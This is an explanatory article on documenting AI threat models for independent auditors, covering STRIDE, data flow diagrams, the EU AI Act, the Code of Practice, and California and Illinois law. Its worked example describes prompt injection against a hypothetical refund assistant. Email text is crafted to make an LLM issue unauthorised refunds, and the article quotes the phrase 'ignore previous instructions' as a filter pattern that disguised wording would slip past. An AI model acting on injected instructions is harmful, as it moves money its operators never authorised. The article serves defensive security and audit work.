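# Audit-ready documentation for AI threat models: authorship, versions, derivation, sources, assumptions and limitations

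## What is an AI threat model, and what does an auditor need from it?

A threat model is a document that describes a system, lists the threats to it or from it, and gives a response to each. Companies write threat models for products that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text and can act through other software. Developers of the most capable models also write them to address the severe harm those models could do. Customers, insurers and regulators who depend on a threat model usually had no part in writing it, so they need an independent auditor to check it. The auditor has to work largely from the written record.

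W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, bases threat modeling on one particular system and a diagram of its parts. It defines a threat as something that could happen and have a bad effect, an attack as the way somebody makes it happen, and an asset as something of value that may be harmed. An entry is one threat and everything the authors recorded about it.

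Most modern threat modelling follows four questions. The security consultant Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the first as "What are we working on?" The second asks what can go wrong, the third how the team will respond, and the fourth whether the team did a good job.

The wording of the first question is deliberate. "Working on" limits the analysis to whatever the team is changing now. Shostack argues that a team that asks what it is "building" drifts into reopening finished parts that are hard to change. "We" sets the point of view, so the people who write a mobile app look for threats to the app and leave the server to its own team. Both choices make the work easier for engineers, but they also mean that a threat model may cover only one part of a system, from one team's position. A reader who does not know which part will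 overestimate how much the threat model covers.

A team can reduce, eliminate, transfer or accept a threat. Shostack first treated the question of whether the team did a good job as a mechanical check that it had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed tickets for them. He later widened the question to whether the work was effective and efficient. In both versions the team assesses its own work, while an auditor asks the same question from outside the team.

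### Documents that share the name

An application threat model mainly covers attacks on a product that uses an LLM. A frontier threat model is a developer's account of how its most capable models could cause or enable severe harm, so the model itself is often the source of the danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors of these developers should look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models because publishing them could help an attacker. An auditor therefore needs more than the public version to audit those threat models.

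Threat catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, from an American non-profit, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from an open community of security specialists, are general lists that any team can draw on. The right choice depends partly on whether the team trains a model, runs one that somebody else trained, or calls one over the internet. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* assigns ATLAS to teams that run or call a model and points those that train one to a different list. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers eight short prompts for teams that call an LLM and leaves out threats to those that train one. An item from any catalogue becomes an entry in a threat model only when somebody connects it to a component of a real system.

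Machine-learning papers use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean what the researchers assume about an attacker's knowledge, access and goals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. A test report might state that the attacker can send questions to the model but cannot see its internal numbers. That statement helps an auditor interpret the test, but it does not replace the threat model document.

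### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Teams often describe the system with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five parts. A process receives, changes or redirects data. A data store keeps data, briefly or for years. An external entity is a person or software outside the team's direct control, and a data flow is the movement of data between any of these. A trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes; W3C describes it as a line between zones that are each under a single authority. The notation dates from the 1970s and had no trust boundaries at first, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog, which calls their addition critical.

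A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email and can issue refunds. The shop calls a supplier's LLM over the internet, so the LLM counts as an external entity.

| Label | Element | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | External entity | The customer, or anyone else who writes to the support address |
| E2 | External entity | The LLM, on the supplier's computers |
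| P1 | Process | The assistant program, which builds the prompt (the text sent to the model) and acts on the output |
| P2 | Process | The refund service, which pays money back |
| S1 | Data store | The support mailbox |
| S2 | Data store | The order database |
| F1 | Data flow | Email from E1 to S1 |
| F2 | Data flow | Email from S1 to P1 |
| F3 | Data flow | Order details from S2 to P1 |
| F4 | Data flow | The prompt from P1 to E2, and the model's output back |
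| F5 | Data flow | A refund request from P1 to P2 |
| F6 | Data flow | The reply from P1 to E1 |
| B1 | Trust boundary | A closed line around P1, P2, S1 and S2, which the shop controls |

Three flows cross the boundary: the customer's email (F1), the exchange with the model (F4) and the reply (F6). The diagram omits, among other things, the card network and the employees who write the assistant's instructions.

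The team then uses the diagram to look for what can go wrong. STRIDE, a checklist that began at Microsoft in 1999, names six types of threat. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes going through the elements of the diagram and asking whether any of the six applies to each.

| Type | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Somebody writes as another customer |
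| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Somebody alters an order in S2 |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | A reply contains another customer's order |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of email stops P1 |
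| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without permission | A sender brings about a refund that they have no right to order |

The list has gaps. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, cautions that STRIDE may not cover every threat and has no category for physical harm, such as a medical device that malfunctions and injures a patient. For frontier threat models, where physical harm is a central concern, that is a serious omission. In the shop's case the elevation-of-privilege row leads to an entry, here in its barest form:

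*T1. Text in a customer's email causes an unauthorised refund.*

### What changes when a component is an LLM

T1 resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can't mistake one for the other. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix exists for LLMs, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Nothing inside it enforces a division between instructions and data.

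In the shop, P1 joins the company's instructions, the order details and the customer's email into one prompt. The model's output returns along F4. If it contains a refund request, P1 passes the request to P2, which pays it. An attacker therefore needs no password, only wording that makes the model more likely to output a refund request. The wording does not have to look like a command. Shostack gives the example of an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve an occasional claim outside the rules than to argue with her staff. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would let this claim through.

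The diagram is accurate but does little to help locate the weak point. The email crosses B1 when it arrives in the mailbox, but the danger arises later, inside the boundary, when P1 mixes it with the company's instructions. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. David C advises relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and accepting that some risk will remain. An auditor should be suspicious if the only response recorded for T1 is "fixed".

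LLM outputs also vary. The same email can produce a refusal one day and a refund the next, so one harmless result is weak evidence of safety. Microsoft points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

The supplier can also adjust or replace the model while the shop's own software and the diagram stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models, the surrounding software and the way people use them can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on.

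### What an audit is

ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), distinguishes testing from auditing. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it objectively to establish how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. Sending the assistant 500 hostile emails and counting the refunds is a test. An auditor might use the result, but would compare it with a written requirement (say, that every response in the threat model has evidence from the version now in use) and decide whether it is good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues make much the same distinction. They describe testing as producing observations under particular conditions, and auditing as judging whether the evidence supports a stated claim and stating the limits of that judgement.

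ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows the requirements to come from a law, a standard or the organisation's own policy. The auditor should also be independent of the authors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered specified no auditor role and that the criteria varied widely. It concluded that these audits looked more like evaluations than audits.

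Threat models pose a further difficulty because they concern events that may never happen. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim is true and applies to past events and results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. T1 is a claim about what could happen, so an auditor cannot verify it. The auditor can, however, verify that a named engineer wrote it on a certain date after going through a certain diagram, that the incident cited in support took place, and that the test ran and gave the reported result. Without this history, the auditor could only form their own opinion of the threat, which amounts to doing the threat modelling again.

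An auditor has the same problem with threats missing from the list. W3C advises authors to choose the most relevant threats rather than list everything that might go wrong, since few people absorb a table of hundreds. This is sound advice for engineers, but an auditor who receives ten entries cannot tell whether the authors considered an eleventh and dropped it for good reason or never thought of it. The authors can resolve this by noting which threats they considered and left out, and why, rather than by lengthening the list. Such notes add work, and Shostack is already concerned that people see threat modelling as heavyweight and slow.

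### The bare entry in front of an auditor

The sample entries in W3C's guide each give a threat and a response, and most add the affected components and a STRIDE type. T1 could easily match them: elevation of privilege, affecting F1, F2, P1, F4, F5 and P2, with a cap on refunds as the response. It would look finished. An auditor would still be unable to answer these questions:

- Who wrote the entry, and had they seen the running system or only its design?
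- Which model, which instructions and which version of the refund service did they examine? The supplier may have replaced the model since.
- How did they arrive at it? They may have worked through the diagram, copied the idea from OWASP's list, asked an LLM for suggestions or investigated a real loss.
- What shows that it could happen in this shop? An article about prompt injection establishes that such attacks exist, but not that P2 would pay.
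- What has to be true for the threat to work? If an employee approves every refund, the attacker has to deceive a person as well, and the entry needs rewriting.
- Which neighbouring threats did the authors consider and leave out, for example instructions hidden in an attached image?
- Does the cap work, what loss is still possible beneath it, and who agreed to bear that loss?

The team could answer some of these in conversation, but an assurance that the cap exists is of little use to an auditor who cannot inspect it. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) proposes an audit method for AI built into the operating systems of personal devices. Under that method, a safeguard that rests on a policy statement alone scores at most 1. To score 3, it must be enforced and have protected records, tests that tried to defeat it, and evidence that it survived later updates.

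## Which laws and standards say what the record must contain?

None of the main laws and standards on AI documentation, as they stand in December 2026, requires answers to all the questions that T1 left open. Accountants have detailed rules about what a written record must make clear to an outsider. European and American laws require some AI developers to document how they handle risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads threat models of medical devices before it lets manufacturers sell the devices. Few of these rules apply to a shop with a refund assistant, but a shop that wants an auditor to rely on its threat model can borrow from all of them.

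### The experienced-auditor test

Financial auditors keep working papers that record what they checked, found and concluded. ISA 230 is the international standard for these papers. Its British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), requires the papers to enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the nature, timing and extent of each procedure, the results and evidence, and the important judgements behind the conclusions. The American counterpart, *AS 1215*, contains almost the same test. It is issued by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

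Under the British definition, the imagined reader has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the relevant law and the client's industry. The papers can therefore leave out general explanations, but they must include anything that only the people who did the audit knew.

Several narrower rules support the test:

- The papers must name the people who did the work and the people who reviewed it, with dates.
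- They must identify the items tested. For a sample of shipping reports, the Financial Reporting Council accepts a note of the log, the starting number and the interval, such as every 125th report.
- An auditor may use an oral explanation to clarify the papers, but never as a substitute for them.
- Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions, along with records of how the team settled disagreements.
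- After closing the file an auditor may add to it but may not delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

American auditors have 14 days after releasing their report to close the file, and British auditors have 60 days from the report's date. According to the British standard, prompt documentation matters because papers written after the work are likely to be less accurate than those written during it.

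### What carries over to a threat model

These two standards govern the auditor's own papers. They do not bind the engineers who write a threat model, because the engineers, like a company's bookkeepers, produce the record being audited. An audit of a threat model involves two records, the threat model and the auditor's notes on checking it. The experienced-auditor test was made for the notes, but it also works well as a drafting rule for the threat model.

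For the shop, the imagined reader would know LLM security and online retail but would never have worked there. T1 could leave prompt injection unexplained, but it would need to include the fact that P1 passes refund requests to P2 without an employee's approval, because nobody outside the company could guess that. If the entry cites a test with 500 hostile emails, it should include the emails or the exact rule that produced them.

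The American standard also requires more documentation for work that involves more judgement, such as accounting estimates. Most of a threat model is judgement. Somebody decided that T1 was plausible, that it mattered and that a cap on refunds was an adequate response, and a reader needs the reasons for each decision. Auditors must also link their responses to the risks that prompted them. A team can do the same by recording the refund cap under T1 instead of in a general list of safeguards.

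The rule on contrary evidence is perhaps the most useful. Suppose one engineer argued that the supplier's model would never obey an instruction in an email, and a first round of tests seemed to support this. If the team later decided that T1 was serious, it might be tempted to leave the argument and the test results out of the record. Keeping them in would let an auditor see that the team had considered the objection and judge its answer.

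Financial audit papers must show that the company's accounting records agree with its financial statements. Threat models have no equivalent check because there is no complete list of possible threats to compare them with. The nearest substitute is to compare the diagram with the running system. An experienced outsider could therefore follow every step of a threat model even if it had missed the most serious threat.

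The Financial Reporting Council considers it neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every matter they thought about, and it lets them discard superseded drafts and preliminary notes. But a threat that the threat modeling team examined and rejected belongs in the record, because the decision to reject it is a conclusion, not a draft.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as machinery. The refund assistant probably falls outside both.

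Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then consider what happens once people use the system, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. These steps resemble threat modelling, but they address harms to people. T1 mainly costs the shop money, so it would fit poorly in an Article 9 assessment even if the assistant were high-risk. Article 15, on cybersecurity, is closer to T1 because it requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves.

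The provider must also write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date and show it to national authorities. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, "as applicable" to the system in question (Future of Life Institute, *Annex IV*). Several items match the auditor's questions about T1. The provider must state the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, and explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The annex, as published by the European Commission, also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk and relevant changes during the system's life.

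On derivation, however, Annex IV requires only a detailed description of the risk-management system. A provider could describe its process well without showing an auditor how it arrived at a particular risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe, which advises companies to use the extra time to prepare their documentation and testing. The duties will apply to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and simplifies documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

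### The most capable models in Europe

Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect earlier, and their dates did not change. According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the relevant chapter of the Act applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine these developers and applied a year later. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents.

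Most of the detail on how to document this work is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, rather than in the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, and others must show this another way. A signatory that fails to follow the Code therefore doesn't automatically break the law.

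The Code comes closest to requiring a frontier threat model of all the rules for AI developers described here. Signatories identify systemic risks and develop scenarios that describe how the harm from each one could come about. They then model the pathways from the AI model to the harm, which the Code calls risk modelling and treats as close to threat modelling. Every signatory must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

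Signatories give the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, normally before releasing the model. The report describes:

- how the developer identified the risks, and the results of its risk modelling;
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
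- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The random samples are a good safeguard because a developer that chose its own examples could pick the reassuring ones, and an outside reader would have no way to tell. The Code also requires an updated report when something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk, and generally every six months for a signatory's most capable models. The AI Office sees the full report, but the public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

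### California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates frontier AI, has applied since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes it as probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the US. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and much of its text follows the Californian law. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

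Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches catastrophic risk. The framework covers the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, how the developer tests for them, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and when it updates the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

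The legal definition of catastrophic risk is itself a short threat catalogue. In Illinois it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
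- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. A developer that leaves out a weapons scenario because the information is already public is making a factual claim, and an auditor will want to know what the developer searched for and when.

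Neither state requires a threat model by name. A framework could meet every heading in the statute without containing a single entry that an auditor could check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the choices California faces in putting its law into practice, including how detailed frameworks should be. The report calls the law's approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

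### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent private auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this audit as the significant step beyond the transparency laws that California and New York already had for large developers. The framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028. An earlier date, 1 January 2027, applies to the disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state's emergency management agency, but this statement identifies the company and its owners and contains little information about threats.

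The auditor must have experience and expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie payment to the result. The report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess internal controls, and describe the audit's method and the information reviewed. It must also list the people involved and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

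The statute defines the audit as a check on compliance with its section on frameworks, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The value of the audit therefore depends heavily on what the developer wrote in that framework. If the framework requires a named author and a recorded source for every threat scenario, the auditor can check whether they exist, but the auditor can check much less if it requires only "regular expert review". A separate rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, which gives developers a reason to keep evidence for their public claims.

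The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets and public safety, though, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The same statute requires audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. An auditor who cannot take notes on a bioweapons scenario will struggle to produce working papers that another experienced auditor could follow. One solution is for the developer to store the auditor's notes securely on site, where a later reviewer can read them.

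### Who may audit

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires an AI developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires a state agency to publish competence criteria for AI auditors by 1 January 2028. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls these auditors "independent verification organisations" and expects them to have shown expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, and consider poor documentation as a reason to do so. Senator Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised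 standard is relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case or give the company immunity.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A customer who paid a consultant to check the shop's threat model for commercial reasons would therefore probably not need a registered auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on any unregistered person conducting an AI audit.

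A registered auditor must report the audit's scope, its results and the documents that support them. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in evidence or access, such as documents the developer withheld. The developer has no matching duty to list what its threat model leaves out.

The independence rules are another reason to record authorship. A registered auditor may not evaluate their own work or assign to the audit anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. If a security consultant helped write T1 and later joined the audit firm, only a list of authors would reveal the conflict.

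An auditor of an AI threat model currently has no official American standard to work from. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

### A management standard and a regulator that reads threat models

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard. To meet the standard, the company must have a process for assessing AI risks, choose responses to those risks, assess the effects of its systems on people and society, and document all of this. The standard's general rules on documents cover identification (such as a title, date, author or reference number), review and approval, and control of changes. Those rules would fill obvious gaps in T1. Certification confirms that a company has a working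 management system, but the company may still have a poor threat model of a particular product.

The standard is voluntary, but AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, lists it as a technical reference until harmonised European standards are available. The listing appears in AESIA's non-binding guide to the AI Act's documentation duties.

The FDA describes what a threat model should contain in more detail than any of the AI laws. Its guidance on premarket cybersecurity covers medical devices that contain software, whether or not they use AI. It recommends that manufacturers include threat-modelling documents when they apply to sell a device. The threat model should cover the whole system around the device, including the supply chain, software updates and eventual disposal. It should also state the assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The FDA gives the example of assuming that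 a hospital network is hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop or replay messages.

Manufacturers may choose their own method but should explain their choice. The guidance also calls for traceability, so that a reviewer can follow a threat to its risk assessment and then to the test of its safeguard. For T1, the team would state that the shop treats every incoming email as hostile, explain why it used STRIDE, and link the refund cap to a test of whether the cap can be exceeded.

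The FDA's guidance is not itself binding, but US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the agency cybersecurity information, and the agency decides whether they may sell the product. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance must persuade the same reviewers in some other way, so in practice the guidance has more force than most voluntary rules.

### How long the documents must last

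An auditor who investigates last year's loss needs last year's threat model. The rules on retention mostly protect other documents:

| Who must keep it | What they keep | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | EU AI Act |
| Signatory of the EU Code | Documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Code of Practice |
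| Frontier developer | The information behind a published redaction | 5 years | SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Large frontier developer | The unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | SB 315 |
| Registered AI auditor | Information given to the audited company, and support for the results | At least 10 years | AB 1405 |
| Auditor of a listed US company | Working papers | 7 years | AS 1215 |

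The Illinois section on frameworks and audits sets no retention period for an internal threat model that the developer never publishes. None of these rules sets a retention period for the shop, so it would have to choose one. It could start from how long customers and card companies have to dispute a payment.

### The requirements compared

The table below compares each part of the record with the rules. "Law" includes statutes that have passed but do not apply yet, with their starting dates. SB 53 already applies, and its duties cover only large frontier developers unless otherwise noted. "Voluntary" includes the FDA's guidance. The last column lists what an auditor of T1 would want but none of these texts specifically requires.

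| Part of the record | Law | Voluntary | Required by none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | EU AI Act: responsible people sign and date test reports (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | ISO/IEC 42001: documents carry suitable identification, such as an author and date | The author of each entry, and whether they saw the running system |
| Version | EU AI Act: system version and its relation to earlier ones (from December 2027). SB 53: a new report for each new or substantially modified model, from all frontier developers | EU Code: a report for each model. ISO/IEC 42001: control of changes to documents | For a product like the shop's, the supplier's model version and the instructions in use |
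| Derivation | EU AI Act: description of the risk-management system (from December 2027). SB 53: approach to setting and assessing capability thresholds | FDA: the reason for choosing a method. EU Code: how the developer identified and modelled risks | The method that produced each individual entry |
| Evidence | EU AI Act: test logs and reports (from December 2027). SB 53: summaries of risk assessments and results | EU Code: evaluation results with random samples. FDA: links from threats to tests | A source for each factual claim in an entry |
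| Assumptions | EU AI Act: assumptions behind the main design choices (from December 2027) | FDA: assumptions about the system and its surroundings. EU Code: assumptions about how people will use the model | Which entries would change if an assumption proved false |
| Limitations | EU AI Act: limits of the system's performance (from December 2027). AB 1405: limits of the audit (from 2029) | EU Code: uncertainties about the model's use | Threats that the team considered and left out, with reasons |
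| Updates | EU AI Act: documentation kept up to date (from December 2027). SB 53, and SB 315 from 2028: yearly review of the framework | EU Code: updated reports, generally every six months for the most capable models | A review of the shop's threat model whenever its supplier changes the LLM |

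## How was each threat derived?

None of the laws and standards above requires a team to record which procedure produced each entry. An auditor needs to know this because the procedure determines what evidence the auditor can check. A team that went through its diagram element by element can produce its worksheet. If an engineer thought of T1 without following a procedure, the auditor has only the engineer's account of how they thought of it. T1 may be equally true in both cases, but the worksheet also shows what else the team examined.

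### Going through the diagram

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide STRIDE into four steps. The team draws the data flow diagram and lists its security assumptions, matches each element of the diagram to the types of threat that can affect it, goes through a checklist of concrete threats for each match, and writes up the ones that apply.

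The matching follows a fixed scheme, which gives 40 pairs for the shop:

| Element type | Types of threat to consider | In the shop | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | E1, E2 | 4 |
| Process | All six | P1, P2 | 12 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | S1, S2 | 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | F1 to F6 | 18 |

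The checklists are "threat trees", which start from a general threat and branch into more specific ones. Microsoft's reference book on the method has 12 of them, and the one for denial of service leads to 20 specific threats. The team's assumptions determine which of these apply. For example, a team that assumes the links between computers are unencrypted can discard every attack on the encryption.

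This method gives an auditor more to check than most. Each of the 40 pairs should have either an entry or a reason for having none, so the auditor can pick one at random, such as tampering with F3, and ask what the team concluded. Teams often save time by analysing one element on behalf of several similar ones, which Microsoft's documentation calls reduction. They then need to record which element stood for which, because similar elements can face different threats. For example, F1 and F6 both carry email, but only F1 carries text written by a stranger.

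T1 belongs under elevation of privilege at P1. Pairing that category with P1 only prompts the team to look for a threat, and the team still has to know that text in an email can steer an LLM. They would not have got this idea from the threat trees, which predate LLM products.

### Working backwards from the harm

An attack tree starts with the harm and works back to the ways of causing it. For the shop, the top of the tree might be "the shop pays a refund it does not owe". One branch is T1, and others might be a criminal taking over an employee's account and a dishonest employee ordering the refund.

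*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of join that also suit an attack tree. An AND join succeeds only if every step beneath it succeeds. An OR join needs only one step to succeed, and the attacker can try them all. A CHOICE join also needs only one, but picking it rules out the others. For example, a data thief who smuggles files out through an insider cannot risk sending them over the network too. T1 is an AND join because the attacker's text must reach the prompt, the model must output a refund request, P1 must pass it on and P2 must pay.

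An auditor can check the AND and OR nodes in an attack tree. If blocking one step under an AND node would not stop the attack, the tree is wrong. At an OR node, the auditor can ask what other routes exist, but teams often erase the branches they reject. Keeping those branches in the tree, with the reason for rejecting each one, takes little effort.

Attack trees may help people find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre with 63 students, who appeared to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, a method that looks for ways to abuse each function of a system. Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct.

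### Choosing from a catalogue

A team that works through a catalogue produces a short list of decisions, one per item, that an auditor can check quickly. The catalogue's quality depends on how people outside the team chose its items. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a useful example because its organisers have described their method.

For the first list, OWASP gathered nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. They spent a month proposing vulnerabilities and wrote up 43 threats. Several rounds of voting reduced these to ten, which smaller teams then refined and opened to public review. In a newsletter, OWASP (2024) scheduled separate votes on existing and new entries for the next version, followed by merging and a vote on the ranking.

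The 2026 edition, published in August, was the first to test the vote against incidents. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, leaving out about 14%. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders wanted incidents to be able to change an entry's rank, but without letting one noisy year of data override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

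The weighting affected where prompt injection ranked. Practitioners put it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Both the vote and the incident data supported the rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third, the clearest case of agreement between them. Excessive agency means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs.

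OWASP's explanation for prompt injection is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims did not report them. T1's first place on the list is evidence that specialists worry about this kind of attack, but it does not show how likely someone is to try it on this shop. The better argument for T1 is still that an LLM does not separate instructions from data.

An entry that cites an OWASP number without the edition is ambiguous. "LLM07" meant the leaking of hidden instructions in the 2025 list and means misinformation in the 2026 list. OWASP also now has a separate list for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. Invicti points out that a product close to the boundary between the two lists needs both. The refund assistant can move money, so the shop should record whether it consulted the agent list.

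### Incidents and red-team findings

A team can also start from an incident in its own product or someone else's. It reconstructs the sequence of events and asks whether the same sequence could happen in its system. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and others drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks. Rodriguez's team asked experts which steps used at least 10% of the attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

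When the team judges whether an incident could recur in another system, it should record the similarities and differences behind that judgement. For example, if another shop's assistant paid a false refund, the comparison with T1 depends on whether that assistant could also pay without an employee's approval.

Red-teaming means having experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It leaves the most direct record of any method: the exact input, the output, the model version and the number of attempts. According to Murray and colleagues, it is expensive, and its findings go out of date quickly because they apply to one model. The team should also record whether the finding came before the threat model entry. If a tester's email produced a refund and the team then wrote T1, the test is the derivation. A test that the team ran after writing T1 is evidence for a threat that some other method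 produced.

### Structured expert judgement

Most of these methods end with people deciding whether a threat is real. Structured judgement means agreeing in advance who will decide and how. For example, in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) used LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, to look for privacy threats in generative AI. They reviewed the research literature and separately analysed a diagram of a human resources chatbot. Three threat-modelling researchers found the chatbot's threats and two industry practitioners reviewed them. Three experts then met to agree on whether each previously unreported threat was valid and where it belonged.

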